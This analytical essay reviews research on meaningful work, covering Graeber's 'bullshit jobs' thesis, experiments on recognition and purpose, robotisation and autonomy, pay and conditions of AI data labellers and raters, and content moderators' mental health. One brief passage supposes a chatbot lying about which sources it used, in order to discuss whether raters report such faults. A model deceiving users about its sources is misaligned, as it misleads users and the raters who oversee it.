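A job might also feel pointless because it is. In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), the anthropologist David Graeber argued that a large share of paid work is so useless or harmful that even the people doing it can't justify it, though they have to pretend they can. He put the share at 37 per cent or more and expected most of these jobs to be in finance, law, administration and management. He thought finance had made the economy more like feudalism, in which powerful people surround themselves with followers. By contrast, he saw cleaners, mechanics and refuse collectors as doing work that society needed, though often for bad pay.

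Graeber relied heavily on messages from readers who had liked an earlier essay of his, and on a YouGov poll in which 37 per cent of British workers said that their job made no meaningful contribution to the world. The readers were not a random sample. The poll also asked about a demanding standard, since someone who keeps a small town's buses running could reasonably answer no without thinking the job useless.

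Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, tested Graeber's theory using a survey of working conditions across the European Union. Interviewers asked employees how often they felt they were doing useful work. In 2015, 4.8 per cent of nearly 30,000 people answered "rarely" or "never". The share had fallen from 7.2 per cent in 2005, although Graeber believed that useless jobs were multiplying.

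The differences between occupations also did not fit Graeber's theory. Among business and administration professionals, 1.9 per cent rarely or never felt useful, compared with 8.1 per cent of cleaners, 9.7 per cent of refuse collectors and similar workers, and 15.2 per cent of labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport. Among British workers under 30, 7.2 per cent of graduates rarely or never felt useful, compared with 14.6 per cent of non-graduates, although Graeber had argued that student debt pushed graduates into pointless jobs.

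A different survey question might have given a higher total, since it is easier to call a job "useful" than to say it makes "a meaningful contribution to the world". But Soffia and colleagues asked the same question in every year and every occupation, so its wording can't easily explain the decline or the ranking.

Soffia and colleagues then compared people's sense of usefulness with nearly 60 other features of their jobs. Feeling respected by the boss had the strongest correlation (0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Next were being able to use their own ideas, also at 0.32, and the boss's encouragement and having enough time to do the job, both around 0.3. They conclude that bad management can make people feel useless even in valuable jobs, and that Marx's idea of alienation explains the results better than Graeber's theory does.

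These correlations are modest and don't show what causes what. People who are depressed may underrate both their boss and their own usefulness. In the British part of the survey, people who felt useless had much lower well-being (49 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65 for everyone else), but that link could also run in either direction.

Walo's *‘Bullshit’ After All?* (2023) gives Graeber some support. According to the University of Zurich's summary, *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*, the study used a 2015 survey of 1,811 Americans, 19 per cent of whom rarely or never felt that they were doing useful work or having a good effect on society. Among people whose jobs were equally routine, autonomous and well managed, Walo found that those in finance and sales were still more than twice as likely as others to call their work useless. So the occupation itself makes a difference, perhaps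 because some finance and sales work does little good.

Before that adjustment, transport and the moving of goods had the highest share in Walo's data, at 31.7 per cent, as HR Dive reports. Almost nobody would call these jobs unnecessary. Working conditions and the nature of the job probably both matter, but neither survey comes close to showing that a third or more of all jobs are useless.

### What support workers lack

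Support work is necessary to the system it serves. If nobody labelled the images or repaired the robot, the company would soon notice. A labeller who feels useless must therefore be missing something other than necessary work.

Workers may not know what their work is for. An Outlier rater who knows the client only by a code name can't tell whether an afternoon's ratings went into a medical assistant or a shopping chatbot. In the European survey, respect and the chance to use their own ideas had the strongest links to workers feeling useful. Both are hard to get on a platform where the client is anonymous and the instructions cover every case. Piece rates also discourage labellers from taking their time over a difficult image.

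The European survey gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It has no category for labellers or robot repairers, but 11.8 per cent of assemblers felt useless, compared with 3.8 per cent of electrical and electronic trades workers. Like labellers, assemblers make things that people need, mostly by repeating small steps to someone else's design. But only 199 assemblers answered, and Soffia and colleagues left out self-employed people, which would exclude most crowdworkers, who may have no boss to respect them.

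Some support workers may also make very little difference individually. Developers often have several people label the same image and take the majority answer. If five people label each image and each is independently right 90 per cent of the time, one person's answer changes the result only when the other four split two against two, which happens about 5 per cent of the time. The group's work is essential, but a labeller would usually be right to suspect that any one answer hardly matters.

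Knowing the purpose can also make things worse. Someone who learns that the boxes they draw help a military drone pick targets may understand the work perfectly and want no part in it. Graeber counted harmful jobs along with useless ones, and a company can need labels for a product that does no good. Better feedback or kinder managers won't fix that, because the problem is what the company sells.

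### Experiments with recognition and purpose

Surveys can't easily separate the effect of a job from the kind of person who takes it. Experiments avoid this by randomly assigning people to do the same task under different conditions. In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid 40 male students at Harvard to build Lego figures of 40 pieces each. The students earned $2 for the first figure and 11 cents less for each one after that, and could stop whenever they liked.

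Half of the students had their finished figures left on the desk, while the others had each figure taken apart by the experimenter as they built the next, and were then handed back the same pieces. Students whose figures stayed on the desk built 10.6 on average, and the others built 7.2. Half of the students who saw their figures taken apart had stopped by the time the pay fell to $1.40, but the other group didn't reach that point until the pay fell to $1.01.

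A second experiment is closer to data work. Ariely and colleagues paid 104 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to find pairs of the letter s on sheets of random letters, again paying less for each successive sheet. Some students wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter looked over each one and filed it. Others handed in unnamed sheets, which the experimenter put on a pile without looking at them. The experimenter shredded the remaining students' sheets immediately. Students completed an average of 9.0 sheets when the experimenter looked at them, 6.8 when the sheets went on the pile and 6.3 when they were shredded. The difference between the last two averages was small enough to be due to chance.

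The experimenter who looked at the sheets offered no praise and didn't explain what they were for. Students still did about a third more work when they had a brief sign that someone had seen it. Like the students whose sheets went on the pile, many crowdworkers submit their answers and hear nothing back. The samples were small, though, and students earning pocket money may care less about pay than people who live on what they earn.

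Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested the idea by hiring 2,471 people on Mechanical Turk, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India. The advertisement looked like any other labelling job, and the workers did not know they were in an experiment. Each image contained 90 cells, and the worker had to click on the exact centre of every one, which took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, the next 9 cents, and so on down to 2 cents, which was the rate for every image after that, for as long as the worker wanted to continue.

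Chandler and Kapelner randomly assigned the workers to three versions of the job. In the first, a video thanked them and explained that they would be helping researchers find tumour cells. In the second, the video gave no purpose and called the cells "objects of interest". In the third, workers saw the same video as the second group and also read a warning that nobody would keep their labels. Everyone had to sit through three minutes of unpaid instructions and pass a quiz, which gave people who disliked the look of the job good reason to leave.

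| Result | Told it was cancer research | Given no purpose | Told the labels would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked to within five pixels | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Cells marked to within two pixels | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| How meaningful workers found the task (1 to 5) | 4.37 | 3.54 | 3.44 |

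Mentioning cancer research brought in more people and kept them working for longer. The share who labelled five or more images was nearly a quarter higher than among workers who were given no purpose for the task. Workers were not clearly more accurate, since the small difference in the table could be due to chance.

Workers told that their labels would be discarded did about as many images as those given no purpose, but less carefully. The averages in the table, which give every worker equal weight, differ by 3.7 percentage points on the stricter measure. When Chandler and Kapelner gave every image equal weight, the share of cells marked accurately was 7.2 points lower in the discard group. The larger figure suggests that the people in that group who did the most images were among the least careful. The real effect may be larger still, since some of those who would have been careless had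 probably already left.

Workers who believed they were helping cancer research also accepted slightly lower pay, averaging $1.34 an hour. That was 6 cents less than workers given no purpose and 14 cents less than those whose labels would be thrown away. These gaps were not statistically significant. They may come partly from the study's design, since people who label more images earn less per image, and people who click carelessly finish sooner.

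Chandler and Kapelner expected purpose to matter less in India, where more people depend on Mechanical Turk as their main income, but they found no clear difference between the two countries. This is some evidence against the idea that poorer workers care only about money, although a job that pays a few cents is a weak test.

The discard group's carelessness is harder to interpret. These workers did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful than did the workers who were given no purpose, so a loss of meaning may not be the reason. Chandler and Kapelner point out that workers have no incentive to place labels carefully if nobody will check them. Workers learned from the warning both that their work was useless and that they couldn't get caught, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

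In Ariely and colleagues' letter-search experiment, nobody checked the unnamed sheets on the pile at the time either. Those students did less work, but when the researchers went through the sheets afterwards, they found no cheating. The students were sitting in a room with the experimenter, which may have kept them honest in a way that an anonymous website would not.

### Changing the tasks

Arranging the tasks better might improve accuracy, even if purpose alone doesn't. Knaeble and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to judge 44 car advertisements on four points, such as whether the picture showed joy or social status. Every worker made the same 176 decisions. Some judged all the images on one point before starting the next, some judged all four points on one image before seeing the next, and the rest received the decisions in random order. The analysis covered 176 people, who each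 earned $9.15 for about an hour.

Workers rated random order as less varied than going through one point at a time, at 0.36 compared with 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Workers who finished one image before seeing the next felt the most freedom, at 0.65 compared with 0.51 for random order, and gave 14.4 correct answers a minute compared with 12.5. Accuracy was about 85 per cent in every group, and well-being did not differ.

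Developers often present questions in something like random order without meaning to. In active learning, the software selects the examples with the least certain predictions for people to label, because those labels should improve the model fastest. Workers see only a stream of unconnected questions. Grouping the questions would take the developer little effort, and Knaeble and colleagues' results suggest that it could also save time.

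The benefits to workers are more doubtful. People who saw more variety in the task also felt freer, found the work more interesting and reported better well-being, as self-determination theory predicts. But these answers all came from one questionnaire at the end, and the combined link from variety to well-being was tiny. A larger change, such as letting labellers help write the instructions, might do more for their autonomy than reordering the same decisions.

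Generative AI could also change which tasks are left for people. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American workers about 171 computer-based tasks they knew well. Workers associated creativity, happiness and freedom more with the tasks that AI was most likely to take over or speed up. The tasks that AI was less likely to affect had more to do with relationships and meeting people in person.

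If AI takes the creative part of a job and leaves someone to check its output, the job may lose much of what made it worth doing. Many support jobs consist of such checking. Ranjit and colleagues' survey shows what people could lose, but it did not follow anyone whose job changed in this way, so it doesn't show whether anyone has lost it. Some people may enjoy a creative task more when AI does the tedious parts.

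### From one task to years in a job

Chandler and Kapelner expect their findings to apply to other short-term work, such as temping, but not to the choice of a career. The workers in the cancer research group heard words such as "tumour" and "cells" sixteen times before labelling the first image, and most finished within about an hour. After six months without hearing whether any patient had benefited, a labeller might stop believing in the work's stated purpose or stop thinking about it. A doctor or a repair technician, by contrast, keeps seeing the results of the work.

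The harm from bad conditions could also build up too slowly for a short task to reveal. A labeller might be merely annoyed by one rejected batch but conclude after a year of unexplained rejections that effort makes no difference. But people also adapt, and some labellers may come to care more about their colleagues or their free time than about what the labels are for.

People who hate a job tend to leave it. A survey of labellers with three years' experience would miss everyone who quit in the first month, so it might make the work look better than it is. Measuring the harm to workers properly would mean following people from their first day, including those who leave, and comparing them with similar people who took other jobs.

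Short experiments are more informative about care, because a rater decides on every task how careful to be. Workers in the discard group missed 11.7 per cent of the cells, meaning they placed no mark within five pixels, compared with 9.6 per cent in the group given no purpose for the work. Accuracy was only about two percentage points lower, but the discard group missed about a fifth more cells. A similar loss of care among people who read a model's answers could let many faults through.

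Reporting a fault takes more effort than placing a mark, and often nobody has asked for it. Suppose a rater who is paid per task notices that a chatbot has lied about which sources it used. Writing to the platform takes five unpaid minutes. If the last three messages got no reply, the rater, much like the workers whose labels would not be kept, has good reason to think the effort would be wasted.

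More checking might not solve this. It would give raters a reason to be careful about whatever the checker scores, such as the position of a box or the choice between two answers, but they would gain nothing by reporting a strange pattern that the instructions don't mention. Rare faults are also harder to keep looking for than cells that appear 90 times in every image.

None of these experiments tested whether people report faults, so any advice drawn from them is partly a guess. Still, telling workers that their work served a good cause led them to label more, without clearly making the labels more accurate. Telling them that their work would be thrown away made them careless. A company that wants raters to report faults would probably gain more from telling them what happened to their last report than from telling them how important the model is.

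## Surveys of data workers and of workers beside robots

Surveys can reach people who have spent years in a job, which short experiments cannot. The largest body of survey evidence on work alongside machines comes from European industry and covers about 26,000 workers, but it doesn't show which of them look after robots. The surveys of data workers do reach people whose jobs support AI systems, but they are much smaller and mostly find participants through unions and workers' associations.

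### Robots and the sense of useful work

Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023), in *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, combined workers' survey answers with industry records of robot numbers. The surveys covered workers in 14 industries across 20 European countries in 2010, 2015 and 2021, with different people each time. The measure of meaning combines how often workers felt they had done their work well and how often they felt it was useful. The measure of autonomy covers whether they could change the order, methods and speed of their tasks. Both measures have an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. Robotisation is the four-year growth in robots per 10,000 workers.

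Simply comparing industries could be misleading. If a country's food manufacturers lost an important export market, they might cancel robot orders and also make their remaining staff work faster. Work would then get worse just as robotisation slowed, making robots look less harmful than they are.

To get round this, Nikolova and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that affects robot adoption but should not otherwise affect how workers feel. They chose the growth of robots in the same industry in the other 19 countries. If food manufacturers across the rest of Europe are buying robots, it is probably because robots have become better or cheaper. The estimate uses only the part of each country's robotisation that this wider trend predicts.

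Each unit of robotisation lowered meaning by 0.46 points by this method, and by 0.26 in the simple comparison. The authors conclude that doubling robotisation lowers meaning by 0.9 per cent and autonomy by 1 per cent. The effects on workers' sense of competence and their relations with colleagues, the other two needs in self-determination theory, were smaller and less consistent.

The method fails if something affects an industry in every country at once. Cheap imports, for example, might push textile firms everywhere both to buy robots and to put more pressure on their staff. When the authors accounted for how easily each industry's work could move abroad, the effect on meaning shrank by about a third. The method also can't allow for people who choose their industry partly based on how much they care about meaningful work.

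### Checking the 6.8 per cent

Nikolova and colleagues illustrate their result with two industries. In 2020 food and drink manufacturers had 74 robots per 10,000 workers and vehicle manufacturers had 629, which is 750 per cent more. By their estimate, work in food and drink would lose 6.8 per cent of its meaning (750 × 0.009) if the industry had as many robots per worker as vehicle manufacturing. Their summary for general readers, Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful*, calls this decrease "staggering".

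The multiplication doesn't fit their statistical model. They did not enter robotisation as a plain number, x, but as its inverse hyperbolic sine:

asinh(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1))

Once x is above about 2, this is almost the same as ln(2x), so it behaves like a logarithm. Going from 10 new robots to 20 counts for as much as going from 100 to 200. The coefficient of −0.459 is the number of points of meaning lost for each unit on this scale, which gives:

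- **Doubling:** 0.459 × ln 2 = 0.32 points, or about 0.6 per cent of 50.
- **An 8.5-fold increase (from 74 to 629):** 0.459 × ln 8.5 = 0.98 points, or about 2 per cent.

The published 0.9 per cent is the effect of a 1 per cent rise multiplied by 100. This overstates the effect of a doubling by more than 40 per cent, and the error grows quickly with larger increases.

The model also uses the growth in robots over four years, whereas 74 and 629 are totals. If the food industry had gone from 74 to 629 in four years, it would have added 555 robots per 10,000 workers, instead of the roughly 20 it added between 2016 and 2020. The loss of meaning would then be 0.459 × (asinh 555 − asinh 20), which is 1.5 points, or 3 per cent. Even vehicle manufacturers added only about 171 in those years.

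Mining offers a rough check on the paper's multiplication. Robot density in mining rose by 2,600 per cent between 2005 and 2020, so the multiplication would imply a 23 per cent loss of meaning. But the paper describes average scores within industries as fairly stable over the survey years.

The percentages also depend on the choice of 50 as the average. With an average of 100 and the same spread, every percentage would be half as large. Standard deviations are more informative, and the jump from 74 to 629 would lower meaning by about a tenth of one, which is a small effect. In the same data, people who thought they might lose their job within six months scored 2.6 points lower on meaning than those who did not, a difference more than two and a half times the effect of that jump. Unhappy people may also be more pessimistic about their jobs, so insecurity may not cause the whole difference.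 But the difference suggests that short contracts could matter more to data workers' sense of purpose than the machines do.

### Who loses control

Almost all of the loss of autonomy was among people whose jobs involved repetitive hand or arm movements. Their autonomy fell by 0.85 points for each unit of robotisation, compared with 0.12 points for everyone else, a drop that could easily be chance. Computer use made an even bigger difference. People who worked without a computer lost 1.3 points, while those who used one gained about 0.2.

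Nikolova and colleagues treat computer use at work as a sign that a worker controls the machines. This is a loose measure, since a payroll clerk in a car factory also uses a computer. Computer users lost about as much sense of meaning in their work as other workers did, so a robot programmer might keep control of the working day and still come to feel less useful.

The effect on autonomy had almost disappeared by 2021. Workers may have adapted to the robots, or the result may reflect changes in the survey. The 2021 survey took place by telephone and reached many more graduates (54 per cent of the sample, up from about 30 per cent), who tend to have more freedom at work anyway.

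The study doesn't record who works with robots, which is its main weakness as evidence about support work. A receptionist at a car factory counts the same as the technician who repairs the welding arms. The people who look after robots could therefore be much worse off than the average, or better off while everyone else is worse off.

In one hospital pharmacy, the same robot made one support job worse and another better. Nikolova and colleagues describe a 2012 case study by Barrett and colleagues, who watched the staff adjust to a robot that dispensed drugs. Pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients. The assistants, who used to know where every medicine belonged, now mostly loaded the robot and put each item where it directed. The technicians had previously done similar work to the assistants, but they gained skill and status because the robot often jammed and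 only they were allowed to fix it. Some assistants also knew how to fix it, so the difference between the two jobs was partly a matter of permission.

### Robots and mental health

Robots can reduce workplace injuries without improving people's mental health. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, found that a one-standard-deviation rise in an American area's exposure to robots cut injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 workers. But more exposed areas had more mental health problems and more drug- or alcohol-related deaths. sciencenews.dk's *Automation is harmful to the mental health of its human co-workers* puts the increase in these deaths at 37.8 per 100,000 people.

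Gihleb and colleagues followed the same individuals over time in Germany and found that a similar rise in exposure reduced the physical intensity of work by 4 per cent and disability by 5 per cent. It had no clear effect on mental health or on satisfaction with work or life. Gihleb told sciencenews.dk that this was because robots had not caused disruptive job losses in Germany. The American figures are weak evidence about what it is like to look after a robot, because they describe whole areas and so include people who lost their jobs to robots as well as those who stayed to work beside them.

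Abeliansky and Beulmann (2021) used the same German household survey as Gihleb and colleagues but reached a different conclusion. According to Nikolova and colleagues, they found worse mental health among workers in industries that were adding robots quickly, especially among men and people in routine jobs, and traced it to fears of losing work. Either of two differences in method could explain the disagreement. Abeliansky and Beulmann measured exposure by the worker's industry, while Gihleb and colleagues used the worker's initial occupation. Abeliansky and Beulmann also used an instrumental variable based on robots in other advanced countries, which Gihleb and colleagues did only for the United States.

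Other studies reach different conclusions about whether fear is the reason. Schwabe and Castellacci (2020) found that robots made Norwegian workers more afraid of being replaced, which lowered their job satisfaction. Gorny and Woodard (2020) also found low satisfaction in jobs that machines could do, but attributed it to monotony and a lack of meaning. Nikolova and colleagues' results fit the second explanation slightly better, since robotisation reduced the meaning people found in their work by about the same amount whether or not they expected to lose their jobs.

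### Pay and hours in data work

Researchers can't draw a random sample of data workers because nobody has a list of them. They reach people through unions, social media and chat groups instead.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the largest of four recent surveys. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises staff and contractors at Google's parent company, ran it with TechEquity, an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks.

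Two of the other surveys come mainly from Kenya. *Life After Meta* (2026) gives early results from a survey of 57 people that WageIndicator ran with Kenya's Data Labelers Association. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* uses a questionnaire that academics wrote with members of the African Content Moderators Union and that the union sent to its network. Of the 81 people who answered, 78 were current or former moderators and 67 were out of work. The smallest survey, in Mushro's *From Double to Triple Burden* (2025), covered 30 annotators in Latin America.

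| Survey | Responses | Pay | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity, United States | 160 | Median of $15 an hour | 31% had experienced a suspension, usually without pay |
| WageIndicator, Kenya | 57 | About $200 in the previous month from the main platform or employer | Nine in ten worried about their future |
| *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, mostly Kenya | 81 | Four in five earned $500 a month or less | 24% had contracts shorter than three months, and 11% had no contract |
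| Mushro, Latin America | 30 | Half received payment only sometimes or infrequently | 71% had two or more jobs |

Hourly rates make the American jobs look better than they are. The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $435 at the median wage of $15 an hour. But 66 per cent of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent received any pay for this time. Someone with the median paid hours and wage who also waits eight unpaid hours earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. More than half of respondents had another job, and a quarter relied on public assistance such as food aid.

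Employment status affects who bears these losses. Among independent contractors, 56 per cent received no pay for training, compared with 10 per cent of full-time employees. Median hourly wages were $20.50 for contractors, $21 for full-time employees and $14.60 for part-time employees. Over half of all respondents received no pay for the tests they took to qualify for work, and passing didn't guarantee any tasks.

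After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94 per cent of women and 72 per cent of men in Kenya earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten men, and no women, earned what it calls a living tariff, which includes costs that self-employed people must cover themselves, such as insurance, internet access and electricity. Women did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month. Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month, or about 53 a week. Six in ten respondents found the work mentally exhausting.

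In the pan-African survey, 44 per cent of the 61 people who gave their contracted hours had agreed to work more than eight hours a day, but 61 per cent of those who gave their actual hours worked that long. Of the 58 who answered about pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, which is below Kenya's average of $590. (The paper gives the number as 42, apparently because it leaves out the five who earned under $100.) The responses mostly concern one outsourcer, Sama, which had employed 48 of the 68 people who named an employer. Sama accounted for 14 of the 15 contracts shorter than three months, but also for all nine of the jobs that paid more than $500 a month.

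### Time and training to find mistakes

Some of the American answers suggest that raters often can't check properly. Clients set an average estimated time for many tasks, and 69 per cent of respondents had to meet one. More than half of them said the times were often too short for accurate work. One worker for Telus, an outsourcer, described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. Anyone who took longer worked the extra minutes unpaid. A rater who kept to the limit would probably miss a violation in the second hour.

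Many data workers also lack adequate training for some of their tasks, so they may be judging answers they don't understand. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that 87 per cent of respondents regularly get such tasks. That figure seems to count everyone who didn't answer "never", including the 37 per cent who answered "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. A stricter count would include only the 46 per cent who said it happened several times a week or more.

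Google seems to have made this more likely. It used to encourage raters working on Gemini to skip specialised answers that they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater might then approve the grammar and tone of a medical answer without noticing that the dose is wrong.

Andrew Lauzon, a rater at GlobalLogic and a union member, said that managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, because that was quicker than doing their own research. If Gemini has learned a false date for a battle, it may give that date both in the answer under review and in its reply to the rater, so the rater's check wouldn't catch the error.

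Raters can also see a fault where there is none. One in Arkansas complained that a model had recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that some psychiatric drugs cause, and called the advice "completely false". But ginkgo extract has eased the condition in some clinical trials. A careful answer would mention that evidence and its limits, and a rater would need medical knowledge and more than a few minutes to judge whether the model's answer had done so.

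Feedback could help raters improve, but they seldom get enough of it. Only 14 per cent of respondents said their employer's performance measures were completely clear. A former Outlier worker spent three months suspended without pay, received what looked like an automated reply from support, and was reinstated only because a manager intervened.

### How recruitment affects the answers

People with a grievance have more reason to answer a union's survey, and this can change the results a great deal. Suppose that 100 out of 300 Kenyan data workers find their work mentally exhausting, and that 30 per cent of them respond, compared with 10 per cent of the other 200. The survey would get 30 exhausted people and 20 who are not, so 60 per cent of respondents would be exhausted, the same share as in WageIndicator's survey. The true share could therefore be much lower than 60 per cent.

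It could also be higher, because the most exhausted people may have no time for a questionnaire, and workers who fear losing their jobs may avoid anything connected with a union. The pan-African survey reached mostly former workers, who are freer to speak, but how the job ended may affect how they remember it. WageIndicator surveyed Kenyan workers just after Meta had ended its contract with Sama and more than 1,000 people had lost their jobs, so the share who were worried, nine in ten, might be lower in a normal year.

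Recruiting workers through an outsourcer or platform would probably bias results the other way. The company's list of active workers leaves out those it has suspended and those who left in disgust, and people who depend on it for tasks may hesitate to criticise it. Industry money can also influence which questions researchers ask. Oxford Economics' study for Scale AI counted "flexible earning opportunities", which gives little indication of how many paid for waiting time.

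Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, an annotation company, but still describes low pay, irregular work and anxiety. Respondents also named financial independence as their main reason for doing the work, and several women said they had not faced discrimination in it. The sample is too small for precise percentages, and some respondents received the survey from others who knew them.

The American union survey has the most convincing positive findings, because its organisers were looking for problems. Many respondents wanted to keep their jobs if the pay and conditions improved. They liked working from home at hours they chose, and some had made friends with colleagues they had never met in person. About a third had a disability. One worker had left a job on a campus after catching COVID three times, with worse lasting symptoms each time.

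The surveys contain little about expert annotators, who might be expected to be happier. One biologist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had wanted specialists, then gave them the same tasks as everyone else. That is only one case, and someone earning $100 an hour for chemistry problems is unlikely to see a union's appeal for underpaid raters. A survey that covered both experts and other annotators would need to report their results separately, because a combined average would not accurately describe either group.

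### Comparison with the next best job

None of the four surveys shows what the same people would otherwise be doing. Suppose a Kenyan graduate earns $350 a month as a moderator and finds the work exhausting. The graduate may well be worse off than in a calm office job at $300, but better off than unemployed, at least for a while. Joan Kinyua, who labelled data before becoming president of the Data Labelers Association, said of the low pay that "at least I was earning something". For some American raters with disabilities, the realistic alternative may also be no job.

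A lottery would give the clearest comparison. An outsourcer with 400 suitable applicants for 200 places could choose at random, and researchers could follow all 400 for two years, including those who quit. Any later difference in income or health between those offered a job and the rest would be due to the offer. A cheaper method would be to ask data workers the European survey's questions and compare their answers with those of call centre staff of the same age and education. This would be less reliable, since people who choose data work may differ in other ways, but it would show whether exhaustion is unusually common in data work or typical of badly paid office jobs.

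The comparison would need to run for years, because data work can change a person's other options. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, told WageIndicator that ordinary employers don't value the experience. A graduate who could have started in accounting at 22 may find that harder at 30. The job might look better than the alternatives in its first year but worse over a career.

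The next best job available to workers also affects whether they speak up. Reporting that a model gives dangerous advice is a small risk for someone who could easily find similar work elsewhere, but a large one for someone whose only alternative is unemployment, even if their current job is bad. In the pan-African survey, 52 of the 63 people who described problems they had faced at work mentioned fear of reprisal for speaking up, nearly as many as mentioned low pay.

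## Mental health studies of content moderators and AI testers

In WageIndicator's Kenyan survey, six in ten data workers called their work mentally exhausting, which could mean anything from ordinary tiredness to serious illness. Studies of content moderators use clinical scales, which distinguish these better, but their results still vary widely. About a quarter of the moderators at one company had at least moderate distress, while more than half of a group of African moderators scored higher than that. Working conditions probably explain part of the gap, and the rest may come from how researchers recruited participants and where they set the cut-offs.

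### What the scales measure

People rate how often or how strongly they have had certain feelings or symptoms lately, and researchers add up the ratings.

| Scale | What it covers | Range | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-10 | Distress in the past week, including anxiety, low mood, trauma and thoughts of self-harm | 0–40 | 10 or below is normal, 13 suggests depression, 15 is moderate, 20 is moderate-to-severe and 25 is severe |
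| Short Warwick–Edinburgh scale | Well-being in the past two weeks | 7–35 | 19.5 or below is low |
| PDS-5 | Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), such as flashbacks and avoidance | 0–80 | 27.5 suggests PTSD |
| PHQ-9 | Symptoms of depression | 0–27 | 10 suggests depression |
| ProQOL | Burnout and secondary trauma, scored separately | 10–50 each | 22 or below is low |

A score above a cut-off is a reason to see a clinician, who may find nothing wrong. Suppose 10 out of 100 moderators have PTSD, and a questionnaire flags nine of them along with 18 of the other 90. Then only nine of the 27 people who score above the cut-off have PTSD.

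In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), Gauthier, Ali and colleagues gave 19 American moderators a questionnaire and a clinical interview. Five (26.3 per cent) scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one (5.3 per cent). With so few people, the true rate of PTSD could be anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter. Even so, the questionnaire result does not show that a quarter of moderators have PTSD.

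*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman in Barcelona who had no psychiatric history before she spent five years moderating content that included sexual assault and child abuse. She had daily panic attacks for a year, along with nightmares, intrusive images and intense fear for her son's safety. Therapy and an antidepressant helped partly, but most of her symptoms persisted.

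Some scales are poorly suited to moderators. ProQOL was written for people in caring professions and includes statements such as "Because of my helping, I have felt 'on edge'". A nurse can help a patient, but *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) points out that reviewers can't intervene in the situations they see. A moderator who doesn't think of the job as helping anyone might rate that statement low even when badly shaken.

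### A survey of most moderators at one company

For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company in the entertainment industry. On the CORE-10 distress scale, 24.4 per cent had moderate to severe distress, and 33.75 per cent scored 13 or more, the level that suggests depression. On a well-being scale, 28.8 per cent scored low. For comparison, they cite a study in which 17.2 per cent of British students had moderate to severe distress.

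An earlier anonymous survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, found more distress, with 34.6 per cent of respondents reporting moderate to severe distress and 47.6 per cent scoring 13 or more. The share with low well-being was almost the same (27.4 per cent). The survey was open to anyone online who claimed to be a moderator, so distressed people may have been more likely to answer. But its respondents had also done the job much longer, an average of 52 months compared with 21, which could have made their distress worse.

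The 80 per cent response rate makes the company survey more trustworthy, at least for that company, but the survey missed everyone who had already left the company. The employer's staff also sent the link, so some moderators may have played down their problems even though the survey was anonymous.

Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and about 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, but the two less exposed groups' CORE-10 scores differed by only about 0.2 points, so scores seem to jump at daily exposure rather than rise steadily.

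The direction of causation is uncertain because the survey asked moderators how often they saw content that they found distressing. A moderator who is already depressed may be upset by posts that don't bother a colleague, and would then report more exposure even if both reviewed the same queue.

Of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support, half said their well-being had improved. Spence and DeMarco suggest that the company's tailored support for moderators may explain this. Answering angry players all day may also be worse than reviewing what they post, especially at a company where half of the moderators see distressing content once a month or less. These moderators' answers are unusually informative because they compare moderation with their likely alternative, a job they had actually done. But anyone who found moderation much worse may have quit before the survey.

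### Moderators compared with data labellers

Gauthier and colleagues compared their 19 American moderators with 26 data labellers and technical support workers of similar age, income and education. On the questionnaires, 42.1 per cent of the moderators and 30.8 per cent of the comparison group scored above the cut-off for depression, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison group drank more heavily. In the interviews, three moderators and nobody in the comparison group had a current mood disorder.

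Gauthier and colleagues report that the moderators were eight times more likely to have a mood disorder than the comparison group. That number means little, because nobody in the comparison group had one and the calculation must have used some adjustment. Eleven moderators had experienced major depression at some point, compared with seven people in the comparison group, but nobody had assessed the moderators before they took the job, so some may have been depressed years earlier.

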